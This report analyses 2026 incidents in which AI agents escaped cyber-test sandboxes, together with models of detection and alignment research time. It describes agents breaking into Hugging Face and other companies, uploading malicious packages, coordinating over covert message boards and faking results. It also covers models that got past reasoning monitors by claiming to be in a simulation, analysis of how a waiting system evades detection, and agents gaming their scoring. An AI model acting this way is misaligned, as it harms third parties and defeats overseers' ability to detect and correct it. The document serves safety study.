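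OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an early message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but OpenAI reports that the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the shared server, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

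The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the break-in with a system that uses language models to sort through its security records. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack three days later. It still did not know whose model was behind the attack, and could not rule out a criminal using an open-weight model.

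OpenAI didn't know either, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents tampering with its internal systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and an OpenAI server's name appeared in Hugging Face's records of the attack. By then, nine days had passed since the first breach and 69 since the first message-board post in May.

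By 25 July OpenAI had shut down ExploitGym and stopped all training and use of the internal model, and it later paused some other frontier work. It is also extending its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to cover training and testing. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule might well have stopped the test on 27 June.

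OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this judgement already knowing what to look for. And in June, the alarm worked, but the people responding to it let the test continue.

### Break-ins by Claude

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own cyber tests, and within a day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the test instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but that a configuration mistake had left it connected.

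Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems ran the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

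Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic security removed the malicious package after about an hour, which limited the damage but didn't lead anyone to Anthropic.

The search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while gathering records for METR to examine. The company then searched 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity. It has since tightened its monitoring and set security requirements for the outside firms that build its tests.

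In another case, an outside tester, the UK's AISI, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during AISI's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

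### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder behaviour, some of it on American government websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports, for example, that when a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in the server to run the calculations itself. It also reports that Mythos 5 obtained public data from a state agency without paying the fee.

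The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a message that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the message as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the message 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). The police had not known about it until then and called the delay "unacceptable" (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

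The tip is doubtful evidence of misalignment. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but not to submit forms. The model seems to have been inventing sample text. The delay is more worrying, since nobody at Anthropic noticed for ten weeks that a model was sending false information to the police. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

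### What exposed these systems

| Case | What outside defences did | How the developer found out | Time until the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face detected the break-in and cut the agents off | An alarm about other activity, then matching credentials | 9 days |
| Three Claude break-ins, the earliest in April | PyPI removed one malicious package; two victims noticed nothing | A search of old records, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
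| Claude break-in, January | No reported detection | Staff gathering records for METR | About 7 months |
| False police tip, July | A spam filter stopped it | Anthropic discovered it | 72 days |

Outside defences did better at limiting harm than at identifying the system responsible. PyPI and the police spam filter each blocked something harmful without anyone asking whether an AI developer had lost control of a model. The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence that hardening can catch a misaligned system. Hugging Face stopped the attack within about two days, a week before OpenAI understood what had happened. But Hugging Face could tell only that there was an intruder, and identifying the model responsible required OpenAI's records.

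Luck also played a large part. The alarm on 19 July concerned different actions, and Anthropic might have taken longer to find the January break-in if METR had not needed the records.

Hardening can also help indirectly. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had published what OpenAI's agents did, and found attacks that at least two of the victims had missed. One well-defended company that detects and reports an attack could therefore prompt developers to find misaligned systems elsewhere. A report would have this effect only if developers keep detailed records, search them and admit what they find.

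Victims could contribute more with better tools. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the records were full of real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready beforehand. It has also improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

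### When a system waits

OpenAI's experience shows that an alarm alone is not enough to catch a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attempts to cause harm leave a visible trace, staff understand the trace 40 per cent of the time, and they then stop the system half the time. The chance of catching any one attempt is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent.

That sounds hopeless, but it needn't be if the system keeps trying. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is:

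1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If a misaligned system makes only one attempt, the chance of catching it is 10 per cent. It may be lower, because the system can choose a moment when the monitors are off or the staff are busy.

The 65 per cent figure depends on the system making many attempts, including ones that are likely to fail. The agents in ExploitGym did this, probing whatever they could reach and crashing a server. A system that understood its position might do nothing suspicious until it expected to win. Developers would then have no early attempts to catch and only one chance to detect the system.

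Ten attempts may not give the monitor ten independent chances to catch the system. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the monitor has a blind spot covering everything the system tries, and that a monitor without the blind spot catches half of all attempts. The average chance of catching each attempt is still 10 per cent, but the chance of catching at least one in ten is only about 20 per cent, because a monitor with the blind spot misses them all.

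Anthropic found a blind spot of this kind when it tested new monitors on its own incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the attack as harmless. It would probably also have missed a second attack in which the model made the same claim. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

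Hardening can make a misaligned system less likely to be caught in time by giving it more reason to wait. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. If better defences reduced the number of attempts from ten to three, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 65 to 27 per cent. To bring it back to 65 per cent, the chance of catching each attempt would have to rise to about 30 per cent. Defences that only block attacks could therefore leave developers knowing less about their systems. Defences that also record and report attacks might raise the chance of catching each attempt enough to offset the fall in their number.

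Waiting is also risky for a misaligned system, because developers replace their models often and a perfect opportunity may never come. Developers can also use decoys, such as fake passwords left where only a misbehaving system would try them. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception. However, decoys can't catch a system that recognises them or decides that the risk isn't worth taking.

### Why the known cases may mislead

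The misaligned systems that developers catch are a biased sample of those that exist. Suppose 100 careless systems each make ten attempts to misbehave, and 100 careful ones each make one. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being detected, developers catch about 65 careless systems and 10 careful ones. About 87 per cent of the systems they catch are careless, but 72 per cent of those they miss are careful. Anyone who studied only the known cases would wrongly conclude that most misaligned systems are careless.

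Nearly everything known about the 2026 incidents involves careless systems. Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way that let it continue with its task. The company found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. This is reassuring about those models, but a system that concealed its actions well would be less likely to appear among the known incidents.

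The agents at OpenAI tried to hide their cheating, mostly from an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read the records of their actions and fail them. METR found faked results for some commands in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. The fakes it noticed were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from the research group Redwood Research, adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. One of the worst examples was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

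Investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which the agents didn't try to hide. An agent that put the same effort into fooling OpenAI's staff would have been much harder to investigate.

Anthropic's search of 481 million records is some evidence against a large number of hidden break-ins. The search first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which don't depend on the model's own account of what it was doing. A careful intruder would have had trouble evading this first check, though Claude did the second round. But the search couldn't detect a system that had behaved well so far and was waiting for a better opportunity.

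Detection may also get worse as frontier models approach the takeover threshold. In December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In the example above, if the chance of catching each attempt fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts would fall from 65 to 40 per cent.

### Stopping a system and understanding it

To stop an attack, a defender needs to know which connection to cut or which computer to switch off. Hugging Face stopped one without knowing what the attacker was. But developers who want to fix a misaligned system have to find out what in its training led to its behaviour, or their next model may do the same thing.

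Stopping a system can make it harder to understand. OpenAI locked away the internal model's weights after the attack. METR couldn't question the model during its investigation, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR worked from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits. It relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and they were often unreliable. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

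OpenAI examined that question itself and found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, for example, was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, but found a way to copy the original and got credit for it. Such cheating became more common as training went on. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work together through an official tool encouraged them to improvise their own channels when the tool was unavailable.

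These findings suggest specific repairs to training. OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to compromise the company's infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That makes the model safer to use, but the underlying tendency may remain.

Anthropic's investigation shows that a first explanation can be wrong. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation. It had withdrawn that judgement by September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI attack and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly behaved as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model also acknowledged possible harm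 more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Even then, Anthropic couldn't find a single cause. It suspects that changes to training have reduced biased reasoning in newer models. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two later models. The later models took that action only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

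About seven weeks passed between the discovery of the first three incidents and this fuller assessment, which is a small part of a one-year window but most of a two-month one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Companies could probably learn more within a short window if they arranged the people and access beforehand.

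### A precursor of takeover

In lectures in November 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was speaking in a personal capacity. According to the host's summary, the main differences were that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

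The comparison is a good one in several respects. The agents found one another, divided up the work, stole credentials and gained control of computers they weren't supposed to access. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. On 19 July, after the first group had been shut out, agents from another internal model found keys left behind by the earlier intrusion and used them to regain administrator access.

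OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew in other agents. The attack also happened without many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. A repeat in ordinary use is therefore less likely, but developers will keep testing powerful models without those safeguards to measure what the models can do.

People eventually stopped the agents, but the two missing elements also make that less reassuring. Agents that saw OpenAI's staff as obstacles would have had a reason to avoid crashing the server and to keep their plans out of their written reasoning. Agents that wanted to survive might have tried to copy their weights to outside computers. Copying them can take minutes, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the breach.

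One of the METR report's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. One reason for concern is that, according to Christiano, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Developers who respond to each incident only by training away the behaviour they saw could see fewer incidents because their systems have learned to avoid being caught.

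## What alignment research gains from extra time

The fourth link in the argument is that alignment research advances faster than the danger grows. If hardening adds six months to the window, those months come after frontier AI has passed the capability level at which a misaligned system could have taken over without the hardening. Only some kinds of research can make good use of time that late.

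### Research that takes years

Training people is slow. A doctorate usually takes four to six years, so someone who starts one at the beginning of a one-year delay will contribute almost nothing before the delay ends. Even an experienced software engineer may need a year to become useful in alignment research. A delay therefore adds more research if the field has already grown when it begins. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers. The number is almost certainly higher now. If it had doubled to 600, six extra months would add 300 researcher-years, as much as the whole field did in a year when the essay appeared.

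Theory can also be slow if each result supplies the question for the next, because doubling the number of theorists then won't halve the time. One missing theory is of generalisation, meaning how a system applies what it learned in training to new situations. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but broke into computers, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon without help from more powerful AI.

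Some experiments take a long time because they measure slow processes. To learn whether a system's values survive a year of use and retraining, researchers may have to wait a year, because more chips can shorten the retraining but not the period of use.

Extra time just before the first decisive system arrives helps long projects only if they started early enough. Suppose a project takes three years and the system would arrive in two and a half. A six-month delay would let a team that starts now finish, but a team that starts a year from now would still be a year short.

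### Research that needs advanced models

Other alignment work can't start until the right models exist. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. Developers can monitor a model's written reasoning only because they first built models that reason in writing. Alignment researchers in 2015 could not have tested this method, however much time they had.

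Overseeing systems more capable than people is the most important case. Today's methods depend heavily on human supervision, which becomes unreliable when people can't judge the work. Researchers can simulate the problem by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, but they can't be sure the results will apply to people supervising more capable systems. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses optimism that this is a machine-learning problem on which researchers can do real science as models advance.

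In 2022, Soares cast doubt on how much extra time would help by predicting a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's capabilities suddenly generalise much more widely while its alignment doesn't. Alignment methods that had worked until then would stop working. If the turn came near the takeover threshold, researchers could spend all of the extra time studying systems that don't yet have the most important problem.

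If progress is more gradual, experiments on advanced models gain the most from hardening, because the extra months come when the most informative systems exist. For the same reason, Carlsmith would rather use a limited amount of restraint inside the sweet spot than before it. Theory and long experiments gain something if they are already under way, while people who have not yet started training as researchers gain the least.

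### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has put numbers on a similar idea. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence if safety work makes the launch less dangerous each year. In the simplest version, the chance that a launch after t years kills everyone is:

P(t) = p₀ × exp(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − s)

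Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and s is the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes. If p₀ is 20 per cent and s is 10 per cent, the risk falls to 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two.

Waiting has a cost, because people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, which gives a yearly death rate, m₀, of 1/40. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, and the death rate, m₁, would be 1/1,400. The delay that gives people now alive the longest expected lives is:

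t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best delay is zero.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

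A short delay removes most of the risk when safety work is very fast, but waiting often causes more deaths than it prevents when the work is very slow. Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years in the top right-hand corner, but a reader who rebuilt the model found that this was a typo and that the formula gives 31.4.

A later version of the model has two phases. In Phase 1, artificial general intelligence (AGI) doesn't yet exist, and researchers have to work on weaker systems. Phase 2 begins when developers could deploy AGI but choose to hold it back. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. Progress then slows as they run out of easier problems.

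In one of Bostrom's scenarios, Phase 2 begins immediately. Safety work removes risk at 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. The share of the original risk left after 1.3 years is:

0.3^0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 52%

The next five years reduce the risk only to about 40 per cent. In this version Bostrom also assumes that people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, somewhat dislike gambling with their lives, and would find life twice as good after a successful launch. The best pause is then 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent or more. If five years of Phase 1 come first, with risk falling 5 per cent a year, the best pause is 9.4 months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and 2.2 years for 80 per cent.

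In the first scenario, progress slows after exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. The pause lengths therefore largely follow from the schedule Bostrom assumed, and he offers no measurements to support it. He also advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers. It is still plausible that gains come early, since a new system gives researchers many things to try at once.

Bostrom's pause lengths don't apply to hardening. They balance safety against the deaths that delaying a launch would cause, and hardening doesn't delay a launch. Researchers in his pause also keep studying the same system, while each stronger system that arrives during a window lengthened by hardening might bring its own windfall and dangers.

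### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this reckless, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. He adds that Bostrom's model largely leaves out what living people want. Most would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for a substantial chance that everyone dies in 2030. Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

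Bostrom replied to similar criticism in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks the view that counts only existing people may deserve some weight alongside others, but he doesn't claim it is correct. That is a reasonable defence of the exercise, although a policymaker could easily mistake the results for advice.

A small change in values makes a large difference to how long people would wait before launch. The reader who rebuilt the simple model asked how long the wait would be if people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls 10 per cent a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch drops from about 19 to 6 per cent, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years.

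Other commenters argued that the model leaves out ways of saving lives without superintelligence, such as better longevity medicine or preserving people's brains after death. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify waiting longer. All these objections imply that research time is more valuable than in Bostrom's results.

### A simple model of readiness

For hardening, what matters is how much a longer window raises the chance that alignment is ready before it closes. A simple way to estimate this is:

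chance that alignment is ready in time = 1 − exp(−qA)

Here A is research effort per year multiplied by the length of the window, and q is how productive the research is. If 600 people work through a one-year window, A is 600 researcher-years. Nobody knows q, so the table shows several values of qA.

| qA at the start | Original window | Window 50% longer | Window doubled | Window and yearly effort both doubled |
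|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 14% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 31% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 53% | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 86% | 95% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The six months from the earlier 7-point example would extend a one-year window by 50 per cent. At qA = 0.5, this would raise the chance of being ready from 39 to 53 per cent, which would be an excellent result for measures such as air filters and software patches.

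When qA is low, extra time and extra effort reinforce each other. At qA = 0.25, doubling either one adds 17 percentage points, and doubling both adds 41, more than the two separate gains combined. At qA = 2, there is little risk left to remove, so each partly replaces the other. Doubling either one adds about 12 points, and doubling both adds only 13 or 14.

The dividing line is qA = 1. If E is effort per year and W is the window, each small addition to the window raises the chance at a rate of:

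qE × exp(−qEW)

More effort increases the first factor, because more people use each extra month, but reduces the second, because alignment is more likely to be ready already. The first effect is stronger while qA is below 1. Large increases in effort and time can push qA above 1. For example, if qA starts at 0.5, doubling both effort and time adds slightly less than the sum of the gains from doubling each alone.

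Lengthening the window by a given percentage also helps most near qA = 1, where a 10 per cent increase adds about 3.5 points. The same increase adds less than 1 point at qA = 0.1 or qA = 4. So people who think alignment is either almost hopeless or almost solved should expect little from a slightly longer window.

The model makes several doubtful assumptions:

- **Time and effort are interchangeable.** The model treats 1,200 people working for six months as equal to 600 working for a year. This is roughly right for running many separate experiments, but wrong for theory that builds step by step.
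- **One success is enough.** Suppose alignment instead needs two discoveries, and the second is possible only after the first. At qA = 0.5, the chance of making both is 9 per cent, and doubling the window raises it to 26 per cent. Extra time then nearly triples the chance, though from a much lower base.
- **The problem stays the same.** Stronger systems may need new methods, so some of the work that researchers finish early in the window may be obsolete by the end.
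- **Researchers keep their resources.** Staff and computing power might move to capability work instead.
- **Developers recognise a solution and use it.** A method that works is no help if a company can't tell it from one that fails, or thinks it too expensive.

The model also treats q as known, but extra time is worth less when the main uncertainty is whether the problem is very easy or very hard. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with qA = 4, or hard, with qA = 0.1. The chance of success is 54 per cent, and doubling the window raises it only to 59 per cent. If people knew that qA was 0.77, the chance would also start at 54 per cent, but doubling the window would raise it to 79 per cent.

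### The dispute over current progress

Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in March 2026, describes two who have become much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–8 per cent, down from 40–50 per cent. The lower estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so extra research time could reduce the risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points, which is still a lot when the risk is extinction.

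Optimists about alignment have two main reasons. The first is that language models learn a good understanding of human values from human writing, before anyone tries to teach them those values. The second is that capabilities have improved smoothly. Garriga-Alonso expects that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, which would let researchers fail many times and learn from their mistakes.

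The first reason is weaker than it sounds, since a system can understand human values well without acting on them. The second depends on what happens near the takeover threshold. Researchers can learn from a failure only if they notice it and survive it. Hardening supports the optimists' case by making more failures survivable.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet truly superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial test is still to come. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that basic methods for overseeing stronger systems had worked better than expected, but that much would break down once models were far more capable than people. Greenblatt also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and could fall to 7 per cent with international coordination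 and large investments in safety. If he is right, qA is probably in the range where time and effort matter most.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that alignment may still prove as hard as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence rules this out. Apollo took eight years to reach the Moon and employed about 400,000 people at its peak. If the comparison is right, six extra months would help only as part of a much larger effort.

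Pachocki was less optimistic in September 2026, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He reported improvements, including that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he warned that alignment might not improve sufficiently faster than general intelligence, and that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. His warning carries more weight than reassurance from him would, because he can see unpublished results and his company earns more if it can scale quickly.

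The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the most pessimistic, because they think human researchers must enhance their intelligence before they can solve alignment. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses. If that meant altering embryos, the team would need about two decades to grow up. On this view, q is close to zero for today's researchers, and a few extra months or years would make little difference.

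They disagree partly because the optimists point to current models while the pessimists worry about superintelligence. If hardening bought more time, most of the systems built in that time would fall somewhere between the two. Neither today's successes nor arguments about superintelligence are a reliable guide to those systems.

### What would count as measured progress

Better behaviour from one model to the next is weak evidence of progress by itself, because a model might have learned to pass the tests. A stronger measure uses model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. Hubinger values these as a testing ground. One team could give some models hidden aims, and another could try to identify those models. The share it identified, and the number of harmless models it wrongly flagged, would show whether detection was improving. However, planted aims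 might be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

Any such measure also has to be compared with progress at the frontier. Suppose oversight methods work on systems that score up to 165 on Epoch AI's index, and a year later they work on systems that score up to 172. Oversight has improved by 7 points, but if the frontier rose by 14 points in the same year, the gap between what developers can build and what they can oversee grew by 7.

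Researchers could also predict a new model's behaviour before testing it, and publish their predictions. If these became more accurate for situations unlike those in training, that would be good evidence of a better theory of generalisation.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. If a system passes all n independent tests, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million attempts, they would need about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those tested.

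Bostrom's model includes a simple safety test, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. Repeated tests are more useful. In one scenario they lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raise the risk. The tests don't help if the developer has already decided when to launch.

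## How far AI systems can do the alignment research

Six hundred alignment researchers do about 50 researcher-years of work in a month. AI agents could do much more in that time, because a developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, research agents cost about $22 an hour. At that price, 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year, cost $44,000, so $100 million spent in a month would buy about 2,300 such years. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, but even at a tenth of the value, the agents would add about 230 researcher-years, more than four times what the people do. A window of a few months could therefore be useful, even if it is too short for human researchers alone to achieve much.

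In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests aiming first for what Jan Leike has called an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI system that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same work, and Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier. People could still check the research and step in only when they found a problem.

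Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current AI systems can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results when a person describes what to do. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme tested whether agents could also choose what to try.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied the simulated oversight problem mentioned earlier, in which a strong model trains on answers from a weak model that stands in for people. Some of the answers are wrong, and the aim is for the strong model to learn the task without copying the mistakes.

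Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

share recovered = (score with weak teacher − teacher's own score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's own score)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model gets 80 per cent after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 65 per cent after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered a quarter of the gap.

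In the main test, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents came up with methods, trained models, sent the models' predictions to a server for scoring, and shared what they learned on a forum. They recovered 97 per cent of the gap in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

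In one of their unusual methods, the agents checked how well each of the weak teacher's answers fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar examples. They then trained the strong model only on the best-fitting half, which recovered 75 per cent of the gap.

The comparison with people is uneven. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. The researchers were also adapting existing methods, and the agents started with the code for those methods. Still, buying another 800 agent-hours is much easier than hiring more alignment researchers.

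The agents did better when people gave each of them a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without this, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered nearly three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Without one, they ran small experiments first and larger ones only for ideas that looked promising.

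The automated researchers' methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics but only 47 per cent in coding, which was still twice as much as the human-tuned methods recovered. The second-best method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

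Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, and they tested only one method, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale. Still, the 97 per cent result has been shown only on two small models.

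The agents also gamed the scoring. They found patterns in the data that gave away answers without the teacher. In mathematics, for instance, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. Agents also kept the luckiest of many training runs and used the scoring server to work out some of the correct answers. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but its researchers had not predicted the tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, even legitimate methods could end up fitted to the test. The results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 97 per cent result.

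### Repairing ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical job of retraining models to remove existing faults (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The researchers chose ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks can measure. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to two days. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. For most failures, they tried 150 to 220 methods.

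Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the distance to a perfect score it closed:

safety gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's overall score was the geometric mean of its results, which penalises unevenness. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score 30 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent an ordinary average would give. A method that made no improvement on one benchmark would score zero overall. Methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were rejected, and agents were not allowed to train a model to copy Claude.

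| Failure | What the model does wrong | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
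| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

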